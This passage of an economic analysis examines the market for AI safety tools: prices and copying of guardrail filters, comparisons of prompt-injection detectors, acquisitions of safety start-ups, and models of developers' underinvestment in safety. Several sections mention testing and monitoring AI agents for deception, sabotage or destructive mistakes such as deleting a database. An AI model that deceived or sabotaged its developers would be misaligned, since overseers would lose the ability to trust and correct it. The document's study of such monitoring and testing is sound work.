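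Anthropic has published a method for building safety filters but does not sell the filters separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how a model generates training examples from a written list of harmful and permitted content. One classifier trained on these examples checks the protected model's inputs, and another checks its outputs. Cunningham and colleagues replaced this pair with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the request. That improved protection but used about 50% more computing power. They then added a first classifier that needs little computing power, which screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate one. After they also used the protected model's internal calculations, the system needed a fortieth of the single classifier's computing power.

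A rival that reads these papers can skip several expensive experiments, but it would still have to do its own testing. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the later systems, which would cost more than $170,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A cloud company can easily pay that, but a start-up might not be able to.

### Prices, copying and bundling

OpenAI charges nothing for omni-moderation, and Google's Model Armor is nearly free. A customer that runs Qwen3Guard itself pays only for computing and staff. Waibl and colleagues put the computing cost at $0.129 per thousand requests when the filter handled them one at a time, and $0.004 when it handled them in batches.

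Suppose a firm checks a million requests a month, each 100 tokens long. Google would charge it $9.80 for Model Armor. Running Qwen3Guard would cost about $129 without batching and $4 with it, if the firm's requests resembled those in the test. A start-up that sells only basic filtering can hardly charge much more than this, whatever it spent on research. These prices are from one point in time, so we cannot tell from them whether competition pushed prices down or they were low from the start.

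Such low prices are weak evidence of copying, because bundling (including a tool in a larger product at little or no extra price) could produce them on its own. OpenAI earns its money from models, and a free filter makes those models easier for a business to adopt. OpenAI can afford to give the filter away even if it developed the filter by itself.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj explain why this position is strong. They apply David Teece's theory of who profits from an innovation to the large models on which other AI products run. They expect patents to protect these models poorly and secrecy to work better, though not well enough to keep capable competitors out for long. They think lasting advantages come from six complementary assets: computing power, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training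 data and feedback from users. They also suggest that a large company might give its technology away to increase the value of its other products.

In this account, safety work helps a developer sell its model, whereas a guardrail start-up has to make money from safety work alone. A law that perfectly protected Lakera's design would stop rivals from imitating Lakera Guard, but OpenAI could still offer omni-moderation for free and Alibaba could still release filters it trained on its own data.

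### Does attack data protect the seller?

Investors often argue that a company's data makes its tool hard to copy. Purushotham (2025), in *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*, credits Lakera with an early and substantial "data moat" and calls its private training data a key difference from its competitors. Purushotham heads Citi Ventures, which had invested in Lakera, and so had a reason to praise it. The argument is still plausible, because attackers keep changing their methods, and a company that sees new attacks first can train its filter on them before its rivals know they exist.

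If Lakera's database gives it an advantage, it should show in detecting prompt injection, the threat Lakera knows best. Waibl and colleagues tested Lakera Guard on this task against PIGuard, an open detector that anyone can run. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of the attacks and flagged 14.4% of the harmless messages, while PIGuard caught 92.1% and flagged 0.3%. If 100 of every 10,000 messages were attacks, Lakera Guard would catch about 96 of them and interrupt innocent users about 1,400 times, while PIGuard would catch about 92 and interrupt innocent users about 30 times. Most businesses would probably choose PIGuard.

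This is evidence against the idea that a very large attack database gives a wide lead on known attacks, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. The two sets of test messages had been public since 2023 and 2024, so the developers of either filter could have trained on them. A fairer test of the database's value would use attacks that appeared after both companies had finished training, and repeat the comparison every few months.

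Machine-made examples weaken the claim further, because a rival can use them to train a filter without having any customers. They help less against attack methods that the rival doesn't know about and its model doesn't generate. To defend against those, a company needs recent data on real attackers, because old records lose value as developers fix the weaknesses that the attacks relied on.

The need for recent data may, however, favour a cloud company over a start-up, because a company with many more customers will see more attacks. Lakera partly got around this with its password game, which attracted players who were not customers. But if the number of customers determines who has the best data, bundling a free filter is a good way to collect it. Azoulay and colleagues think it is too early to say whether user feedback will give the makers of large models this kind of growing advantage,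 and the same caution seems right for filters.

### Skill, early access and reputation

Keeping a filter current takes people as well as data. *The Moat for AI*, an opinion piece by AI Village, a group interested in AI security, argues that security teams are the most valuable part of the AI industry. Its example is Google, which has about 20 years of experience managing spam and similar risks. A rival would need much longer to gain that experience than the minutes it takes to download a filter.

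Meta's record suggests that safety filters are difficult to update. It released four generations of Llama Guard between 2023 and 2025, but the fourth scored 75.9 on the Qwen Team's English tests of harmful requests, while the third scored 79.4. By this measure, a competitor that had copied the third generation would have had a better filter than the fourth.

Developers also have early access to their own models. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) explains that Google announced ShieldGemma 2, a filter built on Gemma 3, on the day it launched Gemma 3. An outside company could not have started building such a filter until the launch unless Google had given it early access. A developer may also invite a few outsiders to test an unreleased model, and a competitor with identical software cannot test it without an invitation.

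Reputation matters because buyers have trouble judging quality. Waibl and colleagues point out that a guardrail vendor publishes one of the few earlier comparisons that measured speed, and that its own products lead most categories. A buyer who distrusts such rankings may choose a familiar name instead, which protects an established seller even from copies that are better than the original.

A leak at Meta showed how much these other assets can matter. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's Llama model online, a week after the company began considering requests for access. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that by the end of that year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were descended from Llama. Yet large numbers of customers kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had computing power, distribution and well-known products.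 A guardrail start-up usually has far fewer such assets.

### Evaluation and interpretability tools

An evaluation tool consists of test questions, a program that puts them to a model, and a method of scoring the answers. If the tool is open source, a rival can see all of these parts and have a working copy the same day. Promptfoo, whose test library is open source, had still raised more than $23 million and had a reported valuation of $86 million after a funding round in July 2025, according to Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Its investors evidently expected it to earn money without keeping its code secret. OpenAI has said it will keep improving the free version.

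Good test questions take more work to produce than the program. Waibl and colleagues wrote some of their harmful and harmless requests by hand, took others from existing collections and generated the rest, and two of the researchers approved every request. Even after this checking, the team doubted one result. A small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, far above the other filters, but the team had used another Mistral model to generate some of the requests. After they had a different model reword those requests, the score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores barely changed.

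A copier can use the reworded questions without doing any of this work, since the researchers share them with approved users. But developers can train on published questions, so an evaluation company has to keep writing new ones, and the copier will need to take the same care with its next set. Building a trustworthy set from scratch probably takes a small team several months.

Interpretability tools range from simple formulas to long research projects. A probe is one of the simplest. As a model processes text, it produces a list of internal numbers, ψ, for each token. A probe turns them into a probability that the text is harmful:

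p = σ(w·ψ + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over several neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token would not cause a whole reply to be flagged. On stored attacks, their probes did about as well as small separate classifiers and required almost no extra computation.

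The formula for a probe is public, and a rival with labelled examples and an open model could train one in days. Stealing a probe's weights is much less useful, because they work only on the model the probe was trained on. *PGuard* compares its method with four native guardrails from other research groups, all of which run on open models. The developer of a closed model controls who can build a native guardrail for it.

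Goodfire's work with its partners is harder to imitate. Explaining what a hospital's model has learned is a new research problem each time, and the result may not carry over to the next client. A rival would need researchers with similar skills. Azoulay and colleagues see a parallel between training large models and early genetic engineering, which spread slowly for years because newcomers had to learn it by working alongside its pioneers. Interpretability may be at a similar stage, in which case scarce expertise protects a company better than secret methods do.

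### What coding agents change

AI coding agents should make copying cheaper, since a published recipe like Alibaba's is close to a list of instructions. They also make inventing the original tool cheaper. Language models already did much of the labelling for Qwen3Guard and wrote nearly all of the examples in *BARRED*, and agents can do much of the remaining programming.

The earlier example with invented numbers shows why both effects matter. The tool cost 10 to develop and a copy cost 6.5. A copier that entered after a year could expect to earn only 6, so it stayed out and the seller made a profit of 5. If agents halve both costs, a copy costs 3.25, so the copier enters and the seller's income falls from 15 to 9. But the tool now costs only 5 to develop, so the seller still makes a profit of 4 and builds it. If agents halve only the cost of copying, the seller would spend 10 to earn 9, so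 it does not build the tool.

Faster copying could reverse the first result. Suppose both costs fall by half, but copies now arrive after six months. Three copiers can then enter the market, each earning slightly more than its copy cost. The original seller earns about 4.9 in total, just less than the 5 it spent. So lower costs do not guarantee more invention if agents also shorten the lead time and bring in more competitors.

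Agents will probably lower costs most for the parts of a safety tool that are already easy to copy: the program, the machine-made examples and the connection to a customer's software. They help much less with observing real attacks, getting permission to test an unreleased model or building a record of reliable service. This should push start-ups from selling general filters towards work that depends on these advantages.

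Agents also make it easier for customers to build their own tools. A bank that wants a filter to enforce its own rules could have an agent run Mazza and Levi's public code, train a small model and connect it to the bank's chatbot. The bank would still need someone to check the results and keep the filter up to date. But if it has such a person, a start-up could lose the sale even if no competitor has copied its product.

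## How have companies that sell safety tools fared?

Most of the best-known start-ups in this market have sold themselves to larger companies, usually security firms that wanted to add protection for AI to their existing products. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an article from the market-research firm Forrester, lists eight such purchases within 18 months, for a total of more than $2 billion. In 2026 the buyers also included OpenAI, a legal-software company and a holding company that owns 45 software firms.

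The table covers 16 companies. "Disclosed" prices come from the buyer or an investor in the acquired company, and "reported" prices come from the press or Forrester. The price for Robust Intelligence is an outside estimate. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company (founded) | Main product | Money raised (last valuation) | Outcome | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Model testing | – | Sold to Cisco, 2024 | About $500m, estimated |
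| Apex Security | Finding risks in firms' use of AI | – | Sold to Tenable, 2025 | About $105m, reported |
| Protect AI | Model scanning, red teaming, guardrails | At least $60m ($400m) | Sold to Palo Alto Networks, July 2025 | $634.5m, disclosed |
| Prompt Security (2023) | Monitoring staff use of AI | Under $30m | Sold to SentinelOne, September 2025 | About $180m, disclosed |
| Aim Security | Governing firms' use of AI | – | Sold to Cato Networks, 2025 | $300–350m, reported |
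| Pangea | Detecting attacks on AI | – | Sold to CrowdStrike, 2025 | $260m, reported |
| Lakera (2021) | Guardrails | $30m | Sold to Check Point, late 2025 | About $190m, disclosed |
| CalypsoAI (2018) | Red teaming and guardrails | Over $40m | Sold to F5, 2025 | $180m, disclosed |
| Chatterbox Labs (2011) | Safety tests and guardrails | – | Sold to Red Hat, 2025 | – |
| Humanloop | Evaluation | – | Joined Anthropic; product closed | – |
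| Helicone | Monitoring | – | Sold; product in maintenance only | – |
| Promptfoo | Evaluation and red teaming | Over $23m ($86m) | Sale to OpenAI announced, March 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Guardrails AI (about 2023) | Guardrails and simulated users | – | Sold to Harvey, September 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Haize Labs (2024) | Red teaming and monitoring | – | Sold to Beacon, September 2026 | Undisclosed |
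| Alice (about 2018) | Red teaming and guardrails | $280m ($700m–1bn) | Still raising money, August 2026 | – |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | – | Still raising money when last reported | – |

### How far to trust the prices

Early reports of acquisition prices tended to be well above what the buyers later disclosed. Forrester put the price of Lakera at about $300 million, but Check Point told its shareholders that it had paid about $190 million in net cash. "Net" normally means after subtracting the cash that the acquired company held, but Lakera had raised $30 million, so its cash is unlikely to explain the $110 million difference. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) repeated an Israeli newspaper's figure of $250–300 million, but SentinelOne later put the price at about $180 million in cash and shares.

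Estimates for Protect AI were closer to the recorded price. SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI* cited a range of $650–700 million, and Palo Alto Networks recorded $634.5 million in its accounts. The difference may only depend on what counts as part of the price. Palo Alto gave Protect AI's employees share awards worth $106.5 million, but it counted only $27.1 million of them in the price because the rest was pay for future work. Counting all the awards would bring the total to $713.9 million. Similar awards might also explain some of the gap for Lakera and Prompt Security.

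If the other reported prices are as inflated as those two were, the true ones could be about a third lower, but the purchases would still add up to a lot of money. Using the disclosed prices in Forrester's list lowers its total from roughly $2.6 billion to $2.4 billion.

### What investors made

A simple measure of an investment's success is the sale price divided by the money raised. CalypsoAI's ratio is about 4.5 or slightly less, because its lead investor, Paladin Capital Group, says only that the company raised more than $40 million. Lakera's is about 6.3. For Prompt Security, the newspaper's figure was more than ten times what the company had raised, so it had raised less than $30 million, and its ratio at the disclosed price is above 6. Protect AI raised $60 million in a single round in August 2024, so its ratio must be below 10.6.

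These ratios do not measure what any particular investor earned. Paladin led a $13 million round for CalypsoAI in 2020 and another of $23 million in 2023. A dollar that grew to $4.50 would have earned 35% a year over five years, or about 110% a year over two. In practice, the 2020 investors probably paid less per share and got back a larger multiple. Protect AI's last investors bought in at a valuation of $400 million, and the company sold 11 months later for about 1.6 times that, a good return but far below 10.6.

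The terms of the investment also affect how much founders receive from a sale. Investors in start-ups often have the right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. Suppose investors put $40 million into a company for half its shares. If it sells for $50 million, they can take $40 million, leaving $10 million for everybody else. If it sells for $180 million, they would do better to take their half, so the right would make no difference. Founders can therefore end up with almost nothing when their company sells for a little more than it raised, even though the sale looks like a success from outside.

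The ratios also leave out failures. None of the 16 companies ran out of money, so the table is probably not a fair sample of start-ups. Buyers and investors announce sales, but a start-up that fails may close without an announcement. The closest cases to closures in the table are Humanloop and Helicone. According to Grepture, which sells a competing product, Humanloop shut its product down after joining Anthropic, and Helicone stopped developing its product after the company was sold.

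Failures could offset much of the gain from successful start-ups. For example, if a fund invested equal amounts in ten start-ups, and three returned 4.5 times the money after five years while seven returned nothing, the fund would get back 1.35 times what it invested. That is about 6% a year, a poor reward for the risk. Nobody has published the share of safety-tool start-ups that fail, so we can't tell from the disclosed sales whether the typical investment paid off.

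### What the buyers paid for

In accounting for its purchase of Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks valued the technology at $70 million, or 11% of the price, and expected it to last five years. Another $50.5 million of the price covered Protect AI's own cash. Palo Alto recorded $515.8 million as goodwill, the part of a price that the buyer cannot assign to a separate asset, and attributed it mainly to Protect AI's workforce and the benefits it expected from combining the technology with its own products. The company put no separate value on Protect AI's customers, although a year earlier it had valued the customer relationships of a security business it bought from IBM at $464 million.

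A rival that copied Protect AI's code would therefore have obtained only a small part of what Palo Alto paid for. This inference is uncertain because goodwill is whatever remains of the price after the identifiable net assets are subtracted, so it also includes anything Palo Alto paid to enter the market sooner than it could have on its own. Palo Alto put the technology and the team into Prisma AIRS, a platform it was already selling.

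Forrester similarly says the buyers wanted researchers with doctorates, a product they could sell quickly and signs that large companies were interested. Most of all, each wanted to avoid being the only big security vendor with nothing to offer on AI. Such a vendor may pay more than the tool is worth to its users, because it is also paying to keep its own customers. Some of the price then reflects income shifted between firms, as in Hirshleifer's argument about private gains from information.

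According to Forrester, the founders had reason to sell early because customers' security budgets were tight and a small company could not hire enough people to satisfy each country's rules about where suppliers must be based. Forrester does not list copying as a reason, but a founder who worried about it might still describe the problem as tight budgets, since a tight budget reduces sales most when the customer can get something similar for free.

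### Promptfoo, Guardrails AI and Haize Labs

Three of the 2026 sales are useful to compare because the buyers were not security vendors and the sales left the tools in quite different positions.

OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026, eight months after the start-up raised $18.4 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and manage AI agents. This would give Frontier automated red teaming and records of what each test found. OpenAI could have used Promptfoo's open-source library for free, but the library did not include the paid features, the relationships with large companies or the engineers. Kovacs quotes an OpenAI executive who praised the team's "deep engineering expertise" in testing AI systems.

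Promptfoo's library remains free, but a bank that uses it to compare OpenAI's models with Google's now relies on OpenAI for the test. If OpenAI changed the code to favour its own models, other programmers could see the change and maintain their own version, although customers of the paid features have less protection.

Guardrails AI had also given away its main product, a framework for building guardrails. It charged for a service that ran the checks on its own servers, according to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools. In a notice to users, Guardrails AI set 6 August 2026 as the final date for these hosted checks and its private registry, and moved the individual checks to the public site for Python packages. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, announced that it had bought the company on 9 September.

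The company may have closed the paid service because customers would not pay for something they could run themselves. That would fit the copying explanation well, with the company's own free version as the copy. Or the founders may have already been negotiating the sale, or have become more interested in Snowglobe, their newer product, which uses simulated users to find an agent's mistakes. The dates are consistent with any of these reasons.

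Harvey (2026) said that both founders and their team would join its engineering organisation, and that their "know-how" would go into every agent it ships. In March, Harvey had described an unrelated acquisition as its second of the year "focused on talent", and this one looks similar. Harvey could easily afford it, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, put its recurring revenue at more than $400 million a year. Mistakes in legal work are expensive for Harvey and its clients, so Harvey has a good reason to pay for better checks even if nobody else buys them.

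Developers were downloading the free framework more than 250,000 times a month at the time of the sale. Its licence lets them keep using and changing the framework but does not require Harvey to maintain it, and Harvey did not promise to do so in its announcement.

Haize Labs sold red teaming, guardrails and monitoring to leading AI developers and large companies. On 17 September 2026, Beacon, a Toronto company that buys software firms, announced its purchase of Haize Labs, which was then about two years old. In *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong*, Dina (2026) reports that the team will become Beacon's research group and that Haize Labs' chief executive will become vice president of AI research. The group will build AI systems for the 45 firms that Beacon owns, whose customers include campgrounds and construction companies.

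Beacon seems to have paid mainly for people who know how AI systems fail. It did not need Haize's customers, who are very different from its own. Small businesses that could never have hired Haize may now benefit from its work. But AI developers have lost an independent supplier unless Beacon lets the team keep outside clients.

In each of these cases, others could have copied much of the software but not the team. For society, the greater worry may be that too few people can use what the teams produce. Promptfoo's new owner has a reason to keep the tool widely available, because every company that tests an agent with it is a possible customer for Frontier. Harvey and Beacon gain much less from outside users.

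An open licence gives users little protection if nobody updates the tool. Protect AI's LLM Guard was a popular free guardrail. Grepture reports that development slowed after Palo Alto bought Protect AI and that the maintainers archived the project in July 2026. But a sale can also benefit open-source software. Red Hat, which bought Chatterbox Labs, said it would add the company's technology to an open-source platform. It called safety testing and guardrails "table stakes" for such platforms, meaning that a platform needs them to compete at all.

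### Tools for severe risks

Lakera, CalypsoAI and Prompt Security mostly sold protection to the companies that an attack would harm. Tests of whether a model might deceive its developers or sabotage their work have a smaller market, because only a few developers and governments have a use for the results, and the harm from such a model could fall on people who have no contract with its developer.

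Apollo Research, the outside evaluator that makes Watcher, began in this smaller market as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles another group's money and legal affairs. Its early clients included the UK government's AI safety institute, which hired it to develop tests for deception. By December 2024 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring gifts of at least a million dollars, and its leaders were spending much of their time raising money (Apollo Research, 2024). Its clients valued the work, but their payments evidently did not cover its costs.

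In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because demand for its research and tests was growing and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. Investors offered more than the company wanted to raise in its first round. The new company hired a specialist firm to value the intellectual property it needed, then bought it from the nonprofit at that price. It also reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

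The investors funded Apollo's new product arm, whose first project was monitoring AI agents that write code. A company that uses such agents loses its own data or time when they go wrong, so it has a commercial reason to buy the monitor. Donations continued to support Apollo's governance work and part of its research, including some work that mostly protects people other than the customer.

We would expect that division if the externality explanation were right. The copying explanation fits it less well. A large developer could build a rival to Watcher, and OpenAI or Google could include one with their coding agents for free, but Apollo's investors put money in despite that risk. Their willingness to fund the monitor is only weak evidence about the tests for deception, though, because they had no chance to turn those down separately.

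Luthien, a smaller safety organisation, made the same change. It complained that grants moved more slowly than the market for coding agents, and it wanted to join a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. For such an organisation, the choice of legal form depends partly on which funders can decide quickly.

### The argument over for-profit safety companies

Apollo's chief executive has argued for selling safety products, provided that what customers pay for is close enough to what reduces extreme risks. Otherwise, customers will pull the company towards profitable work that does little for safety. The chief executive thinks monitoring probably meets this condition. Many companies want to catch an agent that deletes a database by mistake, and the same methods may also help to catch an agent that deceives people on purpose. This argument assumes that future dangerous systems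 will resemble current ones, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

One person considering building a monitor doubted whether it would be a safety product. It might just make AI more reliable for business, which the commercial teams at AI companies would do anyway. If so, it would make AI more profitable and perhaps speed up its development. The chief executive answered that better monitors would raise productivity a little but would hardly affect the most advanced models, which hundreds of people already work on full time.

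Others thought that founders worry too much about choosing the right product at the start, since many successful companies change direction at least once. A safety company could sell whatever customers want, then use the money and staff to build something more important. That plan depends on the founders still wanting to build it after years of serving customers. Critics of for-profit safety work often cite OpenAI as a warning. It started as a nonprofit, created a for-profit arm in 2019, and had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement by 2024.

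Supporters reply that nonprofits can drift too, since a research group may spend years on work that appeals to its funders but that nobody uses. A company finds out quickly if people won't buy its product. They also point to the money available. One AI start-up raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest funders of AI safety give in a year.

Copying comes up in this debate mainly as a benefit. One objection is that if safety work is profitable, other firms will do it, so people who care about safety should work on problems that the market ignores. On this view, competitors are welcome because they give society the tools without anyone having to make a sacrifice. Apollo's chief executive replied that firms interested only in profit would make worse safety products, and that a company with a mission can set standards for the rest.

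A founder who wants to reduce risk may therefore be glad when a competitor copies a good monitor, even though the founder's investors lose money. This weakens the copying explanation for companies whose mission is to reduce risk, but only partly, because they still need investors and most investors want their money back.

Secrecy is harder to avoid. A company that monitors real coding agents will collect examples of misbehaviour that safety researchers badly need, but many of them will contain customers' private code. The company may be unable to share this data even if it wants to, so it keeps something competitors lack while researchers have less to study.

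### Access to unreleased models

Even with excellent tests, an outside evaluator may learn little if the developer gives it only a few days with a finished model. In September 2026, Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. It looked for deception and sabotage in six test environments. Later that month, Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. It wanted evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees.

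Anthropic and OpenAI moved in this direction soon afterwards. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators that would work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In its pilot, Apollo placed six people at OpenAI for four months to examine training, testing and the company's own use of its models.

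A competitor that copies Apollo's published tests still lacks the experience Apollo's staff gained from four months inside OpenAI. Those staff will have learned how a developer trains and uses its models and which questions to ask next time, and they may have earned enough trust to be invited back. By Arrow's reasoning, this should make evaluators more willing to spend money on new methods, because a competitor would need more than the method to replace them.

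The developer controls this access, which makes it a vulnerable asset. OpenAI could reduce its value to Apollo by ending an agreement or admitting ten more evaluators. A buyer of Apollo could not be sure of keeping the access. An evaluator that depends on invitations may also be reluctant to publish a harsh report. The right to publish without a veto helps, but the developer can still decline to invite the evaluator again.

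An evaluator's access to the largest developers can also discourage investment in its competitors. An investor may hesitate to fund a new evaluator that has better tests but no access to those developers. Protecting the new evaluator's tests from copying would not give it that access.

*Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) reports that Alice tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release, using an archive of harmful online material that it has built up over eight years. Alice raised $140 million in August 2026, more than four times the total Lakera had raised by 2024. Its chief executive said the round valued the company at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers gave figures between $700 million and $800 million.

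### Did the prospect of a sale attract investment?

If easy copying deters investors, they should prefer tools that are hard to copy, and the amounts companies have raised give this explanation some support. Alice has raised $280 million, while Promptfoo, whose library anyone can download, has raised a little over $23 million. But Alice is also older, did other work before the market for AI guardrails existed, and sold to different customers, all of which weaken the comparison.

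Promptfoo also counts against the copying explanation, because it raised money when its code was already public. Its investors may have expected large customers or an acquisition. A possible acquisition gives investors a reason to fund a tool that will never make much money on its own.

The prospect of a sale could change the outcome in the earlier example with invented numbers, where a start-up did not build a tool costing 10 because it expected to earn only 5 from it. If a security company with far more customers bought the start-up for 15 at the end of the first year, the start-up would receive 18, including the 3 it earned before the sale. If the chance of a sale is *p*, the start-up's expected income is 5 + 13*p*, which covers the cost of 10 when *p* is at least about 0.38.

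The buyer will pay 15 only if making its own version would cost it at least that much. Suppose a copy would cost 6.5 to develop and the buyer would lose 8.5 in sales while it waited, so 15 is the most it would pay. If coding agents cut these amounts to 3 and 2, it would pay at most 5. The start-up would then get 8 in total even if the sale were certain, so it would not build the tool. Easy copying can therefore discourage investment by lowering the price a buyer would offer, even if nobody makes a copy.

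In 2025, Check Point paid about $190 million for Lakera, although it could have started with a free filter and improved it. This suggests that copying was slower or more expensive than the free filters make it seem, or that Check Point badly wanted Lakera's staff. SecurityWeek reported that Check Point later acquired three more companies for about $150 million in total. Across the security industry, Kovacs reports 13 acquisitions involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024.

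The acquisitions fit the view that buyers reward people who invent safety tools, but they do not prove that the rewards led to more inventing. Most of the companies in the table had raised their money before the main wave of acquisitions in 2025. A better test would be whether funding for new safety start-ups grew more after that wave than funding for new start-ups in other kinds of software. SentinelOne invested in Alice a year after buying Prompt Security, but that one investment could have happened without the earlier acquisitions.

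The wave of acquisitions may also make it harder for later start-ups to find a buyer. Eight security vendors needed a product for securing AI at about the same time, and they now have one. Fewer of them will pay for a start-up with a slightly better guardrail. A start-up with a tool that none of them sells, such as a reliable monitor for large groups of agents, could still set off another round of bidding.

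## Do AI developers hold back on safety work that rivals could copy?

A start-up that sells only a filter can lose its main source of income when a rival copies the filter. An AI developer has less to lose from copying. If Anthropic finds a better way to stop its model from helping an attacker, it can use the method in its own products even if Google does too. Copying might still discourage a developer from paying for research that is slow, expensive and just as useful to its competitors.

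### Trout's argument about spillovers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, Cristian Trout argues that developers probably do too little exploratory safety research because rivals can easily copy the results. Most of the cost of such research comes at the start and does not depend on how many firms use the result. Economists find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets, and the output of safety research is mostly intangible. The developer that goes first pays the whole cost but shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for another.

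Trout makes this claim about only some safety research. Much safety research improves established methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers have already refined that method extensively. Trout is more concerned about research that might one day replace it, such as work on AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. That would take scientific breakthroughs, and Trout thinks there is plenty of room for them because the field is so young. By his account, serious work on explaining the internal workings of neural networks began only around 2020.

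From this, Trout concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply. He does not measure how much safety research spreads between developers or how large the shortfall is. A young field may offer many discoveries whether or not firms are neglecting it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, and he proposes a law that would make developers insure against catastrophes. The company could benefit from such a law, though it did not fund the article.

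The article's closest thing to a measurement is a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey did not ask whether copying was to blame. When its examples of safety research included more frequent but less severe problems, such as biased decisions, about as many experts wanted a higher priority, but fewer wanted a much higher one. Trout infers that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular.

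He contrasts those risks with made-up answers, which annoy customers every day. A developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage, so he has no doubt that developers spend heavily on the problem. This contrast counts against the copying explanation, because a method for reducing made-up answers is presumably about as easy to copy as a method for detecting a deceptive model. If copying were the main obstacle, both kinds of research should suffer. Copying could still be the deciding factor when a developer expects to gain little from the research anyway.

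### A shortfall that comes from bargaining

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market where a developer may spend too little on safety even though nobody copies its safety work. One developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for safety training data.

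The developer moves first and decides how much data to buy. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model. Next, each firm decides how much data of its own to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. The safety level of a firm's chatbot is

*L* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*

where *k* is the number of units of data the firm buys and *n* is the number the developer has, including one unit that it starts with. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's general data transfers to the firm's particular task.

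Suppose there are eight firms, each unit of data costs 1, and *ρ* is 0.5, so the developer contributes the square root of *n*. Each firm pays a subscription fee and has the same bargaining power as the developer, so the developer collects half of each firm's gain. Each firm adds data until its chatbot reaches a safety level of 5.

In this case the developer buys 3 units, which brings its total to 4 with its starting unit. Those 4 units contribute 2 to each chatbot, and each firm buys the remaining 3, so the total cost is 3 + (8 × 3) = 27. If the developer had bought 15 units, its 16 units would have contributed 4 to each chatbot, each firm would have bought only 1, and the total cost would have been 15 + (8 × 1) = 23.

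The developer stops at 3 units because its fees recover only half of what the firms save. Those 3 units save each of the eight firms 1 compared with buying nothing, so the developer collects 4 in fees and makes a profit of 1 after spending 3. Buying 15 units would save each firm 3 and bring the developer 12, for a loss of 3. The firms could pay the developer 12 for the remaining 12 units and together save another 16. But each firm bargains alone, and none wants to pay for what the other seven would gain.

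Protection against copying would not change any of this, because there is no copier to stop, but more bargaining power would. A developer that could collect the firms' whole gain would buy 15 units, and one that could collect only a quarter would buy none. The type of fee matters too. If the developer charged by the token and the firms' products were moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), it would buy only about 1.7 units.

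Copying could make the shortfall worse, though. Tsoy considers a case where firms could use a free model instead of the developer's. The developer has to lower its fees, but it buys as much safety data as before, because each extra unit still adds the same amount to what a firm will pay. This assumes that the free model does not benefit from the developer's new data. If it benefited immediately, firms would have no reason to pay the developer more for a safer model, so the developer would buy no data and each firm would have to buy 4 units.

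| Situation | Developer buys | Each firm buys | Total cost | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and firms minimise their joint cost | 15 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| Developer bargains with each firm separately | 3 | 3 | 27 | 5 |
| Separate bargaining, and a free model gains the same safety at once | 0 | 4 | 32 | 5 |

Bargaining therefore wastes 4, and instant copying would waste another 5. But the chatbots are equally safe in every case because the firms make up for whatever the developer leaves out.

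That changes when the firms would settle for a lower safety level. Suppose accidents cost each firm 4/*L*. A firm buying all its own data would then stop at a safety level of 2. The developer again buys 3 units, which is enough to reach that level, so the firms buy nothing. If the firms don't compete with one another, buying about 5.3 units would maximize everyone's joint profit and raise the safety level to about 2.5. Because the developer buys less than that, accidents now cost about a quarter more than they would at that level.

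Competition between the firms, by contrast, encourages investment. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, so each firm has a reason to pay for one, even though moving customers between firms adds nothing to the industry's profit. In this second example, Tsoy's formulas imply that the shortfall disappears once the similarity of the firms' products reaches 0.25.

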